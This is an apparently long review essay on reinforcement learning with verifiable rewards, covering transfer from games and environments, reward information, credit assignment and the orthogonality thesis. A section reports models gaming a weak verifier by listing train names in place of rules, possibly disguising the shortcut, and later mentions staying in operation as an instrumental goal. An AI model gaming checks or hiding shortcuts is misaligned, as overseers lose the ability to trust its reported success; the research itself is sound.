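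Variety helped more than additional practice on the same task. The larger sets didn't supply more problems, because a single environment can generate as many as the trainer wants. With equal amounts of training, a model with 256 environments sees fewer problems from each than a model with a smaller set. However, the researchers chose the held-out environments at random from the same collection, so some may be very similar to the training environments.

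Each environment also adjusted its difficulty to the model. It started with the easiest problems and moved up a level when the model was right at least 90% of the time. After 400 steps, the highest level in use ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment. Training on a fixed range of levels, 0 to 20, worked less well, even though it included every level the adaptive environments reached. With so many tasks, nobody could set the right difficulty for each by hand in advance.

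Zeng and colleagues then trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model that was no longer improving much after more than 20,000 hours of processor time on its original training. About 1,100 more hours on the new environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 hours of the original training.

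This comparison is more convincing than the one in *REASONING GYM* because the model had surely learned how to present an answer during its extensive earlier reward training, and the second run shows that extra training alone would not have produced the gain. Still, 3.37 points is a modest gain for 400 new tasks. The benchmarks test familiar subjects, so the result is weak evidence about objectives without precedent.

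### Learning games or learning to answer

Games are a useful test of transfer because they seem to have little to do with school mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play, as AlphaZero did, to train Qwen3-4B-Base on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker.

The first player has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so comparing every result with one overall average would partly reward the model for going first. The researchers instead compared each result with a running average for that role in that game. Without these separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning during training, and its scores on reasoning benchmarks fell.

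After 400 training steps, the model's average on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The training included none of the benchmark problems. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

The researchers also tested the model on three games it had not trained on: Snake, the dice game Pig, and a game called Truth and Deception. The table gives percentage win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The instruction-tuned model had no game training, and the random player was tested only on the first three games.

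| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Snake | Pig | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Random moves | 24.5 | 31.3 | 8.2 | – | – | – |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| Base model after self-play | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

Self-play greatly improved the base model on the unseen games, but most of the improvement seems to be something that ordinary instruction tuning also provides. The instruction-tuned model averaged 66% on the three unseen games, and the model trained by self-play averaged 72%. Before training, the base model played worse than random at tic-tac-toe and poker. It probably lost many games by making illegal or wrongly formatted moves, which would also explain why it lost nearly every game of Pig.

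The benchmark results fit this reading. Self-play raised the average scores of two Qwen base models by about 10 points, but it added only 2.0 points for an instruction-tuned Llama model and 1.4 for a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The smaller gains are better estimates of how much the games improve a model that has already learned how to answer.

The answer format doesn't fully explain the improvement, because training against a fixed opponent used the same games and format but raised benchmark scores less than self-play did. Longer answers also seem an unlikely cause, because the model's responses stayed at about 1,300–1,500 characters during training. Liu and colleagues think that habits of reasoning carried over. They used another language model to look for these habits, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the later game records and 71% of the later mathematics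 solutions. Expected-value calculations carried over much less, appearing in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

Comparing games with other training better shows what is special about them. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The games came from established families such as Snake, MiniGrid and MiniHack, with each position shown as a grid of text symbols. In new instances of the same games, the game-trained copy's average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers did not test it on games it had never played, but they gave all the models 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems.

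The model trained on games solved 63.5% of them, compared with 62.3% after mathematics training, 59.0% after programming and 56.0% with no extra training. Mathematics training therefore produced more than four-fifths of the gain that game training did. The remaining difference of 1.2 points is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems, but each kind of training was run only once, and a second run might have reversed the order.

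The researchers also varied the maximum length of the answers. Game training raised the model's score by 2.2 points with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 9.2 points at 8,000, and 7.4 points at 32,000. If the untrained model had scored lower only because its answers reached the token limit, most of the gain should have disappeared at the highest limit. The test counted badly formatted answers as failures, so better formatting could still explain some of the gain.

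The training had no clear benefit outside these puzzles. Accuracy on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%. The share of real software problems solved fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one benchmark and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, both within the margin of error.

*CAST* (2026) trained agents with 4 billion parameters on Sokoban, Minesweeper or Rush Hour, then tested them without further training on more practical tasks in a text-based household (ALFWorld) and on a simulated shopping site (WebShop). Agents trained with GRPO on the final result of each game completed 27.2% of the household tasks and 17.5% of the shopping tasks. When a program that could solve the games also guided the training turn by turn, the figures rose to 37.9% and 22.7%.

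Both groups practiced on the same games, so the second group's advantage probably comes more from better learning than from a difference in format. However, the method needs a program that can already win, and such a program is unlikely to exist for an unprecedented objective.

Training on several games can also cause interference. In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on expert moves from eight card games. Training on one game improved play in games with similar rules but worsened it in games with dissimilar rules. The models also became worse at general knowledge, mathematics and programming unless the researchers mixed ordinary instructions into the training. The models learned by imitation, which may cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does, but the results show that training one model on many skills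 doesn't automatically give it a more general skill.

### Games with rules the model hasn't met

Unlike the game experiments above, *Witness* tested models on newly invented rules, and it hid those rules from the player. The researchers trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on 22 games for 30 rounds, with eight plays of each game per round. They tested the models on games that combined familiar rules in new ways and on games with basic rules absent from the training games.

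The larger model improved on both the new combinations and the games with new basic rules. It started near zero on the games with new basic rules, but by the end it did about as well on them as on the new combinations. This is the most direct evidence here that practice at discovering some rules can help a model discover others. The model still played badly after training, but 5,280 games is very little practice for reinforcement learning.

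A model could also transfer a method of learning while relearning the facts of each game. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent that starts with only a list of its available actions and writes its own rulebook and strategy guide. Before each move, the agent uses both to predict what every available action would do. It revises them every five games, while GRPO trains the underlying model on wins and losses.

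One agent trained on Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and then played Minesweeper on a five-by-five board. Its parameters were frozen during Minesweeper, but it could keep revising its rulebook. It won 46.9% of its games, compared with 53.5% for an agent trained on Minesweeper. An untrained model that was told the true rules but kept no rulebook won 25.8%.

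The 21-point advantage combines the effect of training on Frozen Lake with the effect of the rulebook. The two can't be separated because the experiment didn't include an untrained model that could write and revise a rulebook. Such a model might also have improved. In a separate test on Minesweeper, agents without a rulebook barely improved even with reward training, so the rulebook evidently matters a lot. Minesweeper is also extremely well documented, so the model could have filled in most of the rules from memory once it recognised the game from its numbered squares.

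### How far transfer reaches

In these experiments, the models had little trouble with new instances of a trained task, and training usually helped with moderately harder ones too. They could handle new combinations when the parts could be used together unchanged, as they can in a program, but mostly failed when one part had to change to fit the other. Practice with hidden rules helped somewhat with new rules. There is no good example of a model transferring to a new kind of solution, and in the matrix problems training made the models less likely to use the unusual method.

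The skills that carry over most easily seem to be fairly general, such as giving a valid answer, working through cases and keeping useful notes. They can help with almost any objective, but they don't replace the particular methods that an objective may require.

All of this evidence comes from small models and short training runs. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and the largest collection had 400 environments. In *RLVE*, adding more environments was still improving results at 256, and leading developers can train on far more. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may result from such broad training. If so, transfer to new rules can become much stronger than it is in these experiments.

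## Which objectives can be trained this way, and which resist it?

Verifiable rewards can train a model toward an objective only if a program can score attempts at it, the model can practically make thousands of attempts, and the scores differ from one attempt to the next. These conditions exclude many objectives, including some ordinary ones, but an objective's strangeness does not by itself rule it out.

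*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. The essay lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. A Sudoku puzzle has at least the first four. A diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

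Slow checks delay training even when thousands of attempts run in parallel, because each update builds on the one before. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, went through 10,400 updates, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines. If scoring each round had taken a day, the run would have lasted more than 28 years.

The essay on verification also predicts, too strongly, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. A computer can check a guess at a random ten-letter password instantly, but every wrong guess scores zero, however many letters are right. The task lacks the fifth property, a graded score. The essay argues that most benchmarks lack it too, and that one can get a graded score by averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems. That average is useful for tracking progress, but GRPO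 compares attempts at the same problem, so a group of eight failures still gives the model no training signal.

### How much a score can teach

When an event with probability p happens, learning of it provides −log₂ p bits of information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information from one pass-or-fail score is therefore

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The first term comes from successes and the second from failures, each weighted by how often it occurs. The total is largest at p = ½, where it equals one bit. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a success provides about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014, for an average of 0.011 bits per attempt. The trainer then needs about 88 attempts to gain one bit.

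*bits per sample* uses this formula to compare rewards with supervised learning. A demonstration of the correct answer always provides −log₂ p bits. In this example that is about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as a scored attempt provides.

Reinforcement learning provides less information per token than pretraining, and long tasks widen the gap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course. That is 30,000 bits for 10,000 tokens of text, whereas a 10,000-token attempt with one final score provides at most one bit. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the difference is more than two-million-fold. Longer tasks require more computation per score, and they also tend to have lower success rates, so each score provides less information.

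A graded score can carry more information. If a program can pass anywhere from 0 to 15 tests, its score has 16 possible values and carries up to 4 bits, which is still very little for thousands of tokens.

Even so, a small amount of information can produce a large improvement. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The scores carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Training only 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own.

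*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) speculates that RL can work even though pretraining provides far more bits, because most of those bits concern incidental details of text, while every bit from a reward concerns success at the task. On this account, rewards can work quickly if the base model needs only a small change, but they couldn't teach it a language from nothing.

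If an invented language has 3,000 words and each takes 20 bits to specify, learning the vocabulary takes 60,000 bits. At 0.011 bits per attempt, a model would need more than 5 million attempts, even if training uses every bit. The model could get the same information by reading a dictionary once.

The essay also notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a signal at every token. It concludes that the content of the bits matters more than their number. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information is which answers passed. Both methods therefore receive about the same information but use it differently.

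The one-bit limit applies only to the score. A model that can search the web or run programs takes in much more information during an attempt, and it only has to learn from the reward how to find and use what it needs. The translation models did this with their dictionaries. An objective is therefore much easier to train if the model can look up the relevant facts.

### Which steps get the credit

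A score can carry a full bit of information and still be nearly useless for training, because it doesn't identify the steps that led to success. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) shows when training on final scores alone still reinforces the right steps.

In their simplified setting, a solution has a fixed number of steps, S. At each step the model picks one skill from a list, and that skill determines what it writes next. The model already has all the skills, so training changes only how likely it is to pick each one at each step. Training uses only successful attempts. For a given skill at a given step, Barzilai and colleagues define the task-advantage ratio:

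ρ = P(success | the model picks this skill) / P(success | it picks another)

On average, an update makes the skill more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. They prove that training finds the right sequence if, at every step, the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed positive α, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for any model at least as likely as the starting model to pick the right skill at each step. The number of updates then grows roughly with S², so a solution ten times as long takes a little over a hundred times as many updates.

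That count leaves out failed attempts, because the trainer in this setting keeps sampling until it gets a success. Suppose the model picks the right skill half the time, and each wrong pick halves the chance of success. On a 50-step problem, the untrained model would succeed about once in 1.8 million attempts. So even when the theorem's condition holds, the base model has to succeed often enough for training to begin.

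Parity problems have the opposite difficulty. The input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. A model using the wrong subset is still right half the time, so successes are common and each score provides close to one bit of information. But a correct decision about whether to include one bit of the string helps only if the model also decides correctly about all the others. With 20 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, the right choice at any step makes success only about 1.000002 times as likely as the wrong choice, and training time grows exponentially with the length of the string. Yet ordinary algebra could usually find the subset from a little over 20 solved examples, so reinforcing steps according to the final score is a very poor way to extract the information those examples contain.

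Barzilai and colleagues think such problems are unlikely in practice, because a wrong step in ordinary reasoning usually makes success less likely. That seems right for school mathematics, but less certain for an objective that nobody has pursued.

Training can also settle on the wrong steps. In a small example from the same paper, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The answer "1, 1" always earns the reward, "2, 2" earns it only when the prompt is 1, and no other answer earns anything.

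Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each position, whatever the prompt. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds when the second is also 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2p/(1 − p), which is greater than 1 only when p is greater than 1/3. The table compares two starting models.

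| Chance of writing 1 at the start | Success rate at the start | Ratio for writing 1 | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.5% | 0.86 | 50% |
| 40% | 34.0% | 1.33 | 100% |

The two models start with nearly equal success rates, but the first ends up always writing "2, 2". It initially wrote the correct answer 9% of the time, so it didn't fail because that answer was too rare. Its score rises during training and then levels off, which would look like ordinary progress. With GRPO's formula and large groups, the threshold drops from one third to one quarter, because dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to the rarer successes on prompt 2. A model that starts below one quarter still ends up with the wrong answer.

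*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes a practical version of this problem, in which a model reasons badly but still picks the right option, by guessing or because it tends to favor that option.

### Exact answers and partial credit

Partial credit got the Manufactoria model past a stretch with no successes. It may also help a model that already succeeds occasionally, as Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times.

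The study compared three rewards, with three runs of each. The first required an exact match with the reference answer. The second gave partial credit for shared words. The third did the same but gave at least 0.1 to any properly formatted answer. The study then tested the models on seven sets of questions, measuring exact matches, shared words, and how often the model's answer contained the reference answer.

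The untrained model got 9.2% of the answers exactly right. Models trained with the exact-match reward averaged 27.1%, and those trained with the two partial-credit rewards averaged 30.5% and 30.7%, using the best result from the first 180 training steps of each run. The exact-match reward came last in each of the three sets of matched runs, even though it rewarded exact matches. It also had the lowest average on the other two measures.

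Jayadas and colleagues suggest that too many groups had equal scores. Early in training, just under 5% of answers matched exactly. At that rate, nearly 80% of five-attempt groups would contain no exact match. They did not record how scores varied within groups, so they could not confirm this explanation.

On questions that needed several searches, the models trained on exact matches failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for those trained on the other two rewards. Accuracy peaked at two searches for all three rewards, and among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match models were slightly more accurate than the others. The exact-match reward gives zero to both unfinished and wrong answers, so it does less to encourage finishing.

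The study is small, and the researchers chose each run's best version using the same test scores they reported. With longer training, one exact-match run rose from 24.9% to 31.8%. Partial credit gives a model more to learn from, but it can also reinforce the wrong behavior. The researchers cite an earlier study of models with at least 3 billion parameters, in which a reward for shared words led models to stop giving final answers, and exact match worked better.

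### Objectives with no final answer

Many objectives, such as being good at conversation, have no reference answer to match. Developers usually train for these with a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared reward models with verifiers by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. The conversation scores in the table are length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, judged by another language model.

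| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training with a verifier improved conversation a lot, but only up to a point. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3. The reward model did much better when the prompts were open-ended. A second judge gave lower scores, but chat training still scored well ahead.

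Performance in mathematics improved almost as much when the answers were not checked against a reference. The base model may already have had most of this ability, in which case many kinds of training could bring it out. Yin and colleagues also suggest that the reward model may give higher scores to sound reasoning.

With a reward model, developers can train for qualities that no program can check, but the reward model has to learn from human judgements of similar work. Few or no such judgements exist for an objective without precedent, so developers depend much more on having a program that can check for success.

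### Satisfying the verifier without doing the task

Training raises the verifier's score, which may not reflect what the designer wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises through behavior that defeats the purpose of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a simple case. In each task, the model was given descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and had to state a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right label to every train in the problem, so an answer that listed the eastbound trains by name, without stating a rule, would pass.

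The researchers detected these lists by renaming the trains and checking each answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails. They found such shortcuts in models from the GPT-5 family and in Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, and none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which they classify as not trained that way. There were 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

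These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model with different verifiers. When the original check was the reward, a gap between the model's scores with and without renaming appeared partway through training and kept growing. The gap stayed near zero when the renamed check was the reward, so the weak verifier had caused the shortcuts.

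Some answers put the list of names inside what looked like a rule. Helff and colleagues think training may encourage models to hide their shortcuts. But the prompt asked for a rule, so the model may just have put the list in the requested form.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the harm from reward hacking on tasks where a program could determine the true reward exactly. Training with one verifier that accepted too many answers produced a lower true reward than training on exact rewards in every repeated run, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

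Renaming the trains was an easy fix because the researchers knew a real rule wouldn't depend on names. If nobody has achieved an objective, a designer may not know how to tell a real solution from a shortcut. The model can then become highly competent at satisfying the verifier without becoming competent at the intended objective.

### Does strangeness itself make an objective harder?

Strange objectives often involve long tasks, rare rewards or answers that are hard to verify, and any of these could explain why a model fails at them. To isolate the effect of strangeness, an experiment would have to keep the task, its length and the verifier the same and change only which answers earn the reward.

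One way to test whether reinforcement learning can train any objective would be to shuffle the meanings of the digits in arithmetic problems, so that each problem still had one correct answer of about the same length. This would be fairer than simply reversing the reward, because almost any text would succeed if the task were to write a Fibonacci function that fails its tests. We know of no clean experiment of this kind, though one may exist.

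The closest experiments trained models on mathematics with random or incorrect rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved significantly on standard benchmarks even when the rewards were random, depended only on the answer's format, or favored incorrect answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. Both made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate, while a Llama model gained little or got worse.

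So the Qwen model improved at the ordinary objective even though training rewarded nearly the opposite. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have seen the test problems during pretraining, so almost any further training would have helped it recall the answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes other work that attributes the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, and that found random rewards are sometimes harmful. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can make an ability more usable if the model already had it before this training.

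These results show that a rising score is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from the content of the reward. A study of an unfamiliar objective is therefore more convincing if it includes a copy of the model trained on random rewards for comparison. The results don't show whether unfamiliar objectives are harder to learn.

Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic stories allow a fairer comparison, because the problems in both settings had the same lengths and were scored the same way. Reinforcement learning still failed in the second setting when pretraining had hardly covered it. Unfamiliarity therefore made the objective harder even with the other conditions equal, at least for a small model pretrained only on such stories. This is probably because the model succeeded less often in the second setting when reinforcement learning began.

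Strangeness could also make learning harder for a model that starts with a reasonable success rate. The two models in the digit example had similar success rates at the start, but one learned the wrong procedure because it was more inclined to write 2. A pretrained model has many such inclinations from ordinary tasks. In the *farmers* trading game, for example, models applied a restriction that the written rules had left out. If such a habit earns a reward half the time, training may strengthen it and make the correct but unfamiliar procedure less likely.

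## What does this show about whether intelligence can serve any goal?

Habits from familiar tasks can keep a model from learning an unfamiliar one, so a model's intelligence may suit some goals much better than others. The orthogonality thesis seems to contradict this. Bostrom (2012) defines it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. Whether training experiments count against the thesis depends on how strongly one interprets the word "could".

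### A planner that accepts any goal

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. The definition doesn't require the goal to be sensible, so an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could be extremely intelligent.

The argument that intelligence can serve any goal rests on the claim that searching for good plans works the same way for every goal. Suppose a planner lists possible plans, predicts the outcome of each, and ranks the outcomes with a scoring rule. If someone replaces a rule that counts grains of sand with one that counts paperclips, the planner can list plans and predict their outcomes in the same way as before.

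Bostrom argues that a very intelligent agent would not necessarily realise that its goal was pointless or wrong and give it up. Its desires could be strong enough to override such a belief, or it could be unable to grasp moral facts and still plan superbly. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future suffering except what will happen on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

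Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version of the thesis. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, because an agent that wants to be unintelligent won't stay intelligent for long. It also excludes goals too complex for the agent to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes whatever reward signal someone gives it. AIXI can't exist, but an agent like it could in principle design an AI that can exist and pursues the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to name a goal for which every such design would fail, and hold that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a capable agent to pursue it.

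*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that AIXI's performance depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, which can make it behave as well or as badly as one likes. This makes AIXI a less convincing ideal, but a bad reference computer makes an agent worse at pursuing its goal without obviously changing that goal.

Armstrong also gives a more practical argument. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could then connect it to a human-level AI with any goal G. That AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each option and choose the best one for G, so the pair would act as a superintelligent agent with goal G.

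This works if the oracle predicts the consequences that matter to G well. An oracle trained on human writing might predict the effects of a tax cut well but predict poorly the effects that nobody has cared to record. The argument therefore assumes goal-neutral competence, and whether current training methods produce it is an empirical question.

### Possibility, construction and cost

Bostrom claims only that such agents are possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal might still be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

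A stronger claim is that people can build such agents with present methods. Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it an extremely wide range of goals. He acknowledges that his arguments make this more likely but don't prove it. The arguments also cover methods that don't exist yet, such as copying a human brain into a computer.

The parity problems show that an agent could be competent at an objective even when present methods fail to make a model competent at it. An agent that knows algebra could easily solve even long parity problems, but reinforcing steps according to a final score would almost never teach a model to solve them.

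The most ambitious claim is that an agent is about equally hard to build whatever its goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, defends something close to this. In its strong form, the thesis is that an agent with a given goal need not be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. According to Arbital, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at this.

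The strong form allows some goals to be harder than others. In one of Arbital's examples, the goal is to control a cryptographic code computed from the quantum state of the universe, which people couldn't do however much they were paid. The strong form describes a finished agent, not how much training it takes to produce one. Two goals might be equally easy for a finished agent, yet one might take a million times as many attempts to learn.

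People often confuse these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong for writing that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. The essay takes him to mean that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but says the phrase sounds more like a claim that all pairings are about equally likely.

*Orthogonality is expensive* gives a good reason to doubt that intelligence can serve every goal equally easily. It distinguishes being able to design an agent for any goal from having a single agent that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. An agent that can switch needs a separate world model, planner and reward function. Reinforcement learning often produces a network that goes directly from situations to actions. This takes much less computation than planning every step from scratch, but a network trained on one reward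 may do very badly on another, and it may never have learned facts that are useful only for the second reward.

In a reply to the essay, a reader suggests that models pretrained on text have a limited kind of flexibility, in that they can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have. That seems about right. Predicting text on every subject requires information that no single reward would have made a model learn, so pretraining provides some of the flexibility before reinforcement learning begins.

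### What each source of competence would imply

If the pretrained model already has competence that isn't tied to any particular goal, a prompt or a short training run might be enough to give it a new one. Anyone who could write the instruction or the verifier could then redirect the model. The experiments on amplification fit this picture best, but most of them tested mathematics, where human text contains a huge number of solutions.

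If optimization creates the competence, intelligence can serve any trainable goal, but each goal needs its own training. AlphaZero, for example, needed a separate network and millions of games for each board game it learned. The training method was nearly the same for every game, but each trained network could play only one. On this account, the training process has the generality that the thesis describes, but the model it produces may not.

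If optimization assembles competence from parts that people supplied, the amount of training a goal requires depends on which parts it needs. Consider two tasks with equally good verifiers and solutions of 20 steps each. On the first task, the base model picks the right step half the time, so it writes a complete solution about once in a million attempts. On the second, it picks the right step one time in ten, so it writes a complete solution once in 10²⁰ attempts. Easier practice problems could narrow this difference, but it could be wider if the model lacks a basic skill that the second task needs.

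However, a strange goal may not require strange steps. Making as many paperclips as possible is a very odd goal, but it would draw on mining, metalworking, accounting and negotiation, which are all well documented. Bostrom also argues that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, would help with almost any final goal. Winning an invented board game is an ordinary goal, but it may take moves that nobody has written down. On this account, how hard it is to become competent at a goal depends on how familiar the means are, and the strangeness of the goal matters only when it calls for unfamiliar means.

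All three accounts are consistent with the possibility claim. They differ on whether a developer could redirect an existing model, would have to train a new one, or could do something in between.

### The case that knowledge and values are inseparable

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. The argument begins with the frame problem, which is that an agent can't examine everything that might be relevant to its decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. An agent can't compare all of these with its goal, so it needs some sense of which ones are worth considering.

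Evolution gave animals this sense. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it, and vision picks out dangers and opportunities and filters out most of the background. An animal's values therefore help determine what it notices and learns. Heylighen concludes that intelligence and values developed together and that separating them would bring back the frame problem.

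Heylighen argues that a language model learns what is relevant from human text. It picks each step as a plausible continuation of the context, of which the stated goal is only one part, and what is plausible reflects what human authors considered true, useful and acceptable. A model asked to maximize paperclip production would look into machinery and materials, and perhaps into new molecular techniques. It would not propose using people as raw material, even if those techniques could turn living tissue into paperclips, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

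The argument from planning faces a serious objection. A planner can't list every plan, so something has to propose the plans it ranks, and replacing the scoring rule doesn't change the proposals. Models had the same problem in the *farmers* trading game.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found another example in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. This may be because keys usually matter in stories and games, although the prompt's explanation of the key could also have contributed. The habit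 did little harm, because the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

Heylighen also concludes that models will behave ethically by default, which is less convincing. He says in the same paper that developers must train models to refuse some requests, because a user might ask for bomb-making instructions or a blackmail note. If a model's knowledge came inseparably with good values, the model would need little training to refuse. People also write a great deal about crime, so the argument better supports a connection between a model's competence and what people plausibly do, whether good or bad.

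### Can an outside reward separate them?

Heylighen discusses reinforcement learning in which the rewards for language models come from people who approve of some answers and disapprove of others. Such training would likely strengthen human values in the models. But a verifier can reward anything a program can compute, including answers that no person would find plausible.

When training penalizes drift from the starting model, the formula for the best possible model combines the starting model's probabilities, which reflect what humans find plausible, with a reward that the designer chooses. If the reward has enough weight, an implausible answer that passes the check will become more likely than a plausible one that fails.

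Reward training produced such changes in both the rewrite grammar, where the model merged steps, and the train puzzles, where a weak verifier led it to list names.

AlphaZero is even better evidence against the argument from the frame problem. Chess is one of Heylighen's own examples of an unsearchable space, yet without training on any human games, AlphaZero learned which moves were worth considering. An agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but it doesn't have to come from human values.

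Knowledge and values were in a way inseparable in AlphaZero too, because its network's estimates were all about winning one game. But its designers chose what counted as winning. Heylighen's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that developers can give a finished model a new goal without making it less competent, but it doesn't show that they couldn't train different models for very different goals. Heylighen could fairly reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that the argument is mainly about open worlds.

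The reply that appeals to outside rewards only partly succeeds for language models. Even when the reward ignores how plausible an answer seems to people, plausibility largely determines which answers the model samples. A goal may therefore take much longer to train for if its solutions seem implausible.

### Scoring well and having a goal

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, whereas most of the evidence on RLVR is about scores. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) explains why a high score doesn't establish what an agent's goal is. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

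Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put the trash away, such as recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button at the time, the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about the button. The robot may later understand what the button does and still have no reason to press it. GRPO is similar in that the score usually doesn't appear in the model's input and only determines how an update changes the parameters.

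Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors an agent that seeks red objects just as much as one that seeks rewards. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for spreading genes but produced people who care about many other things.

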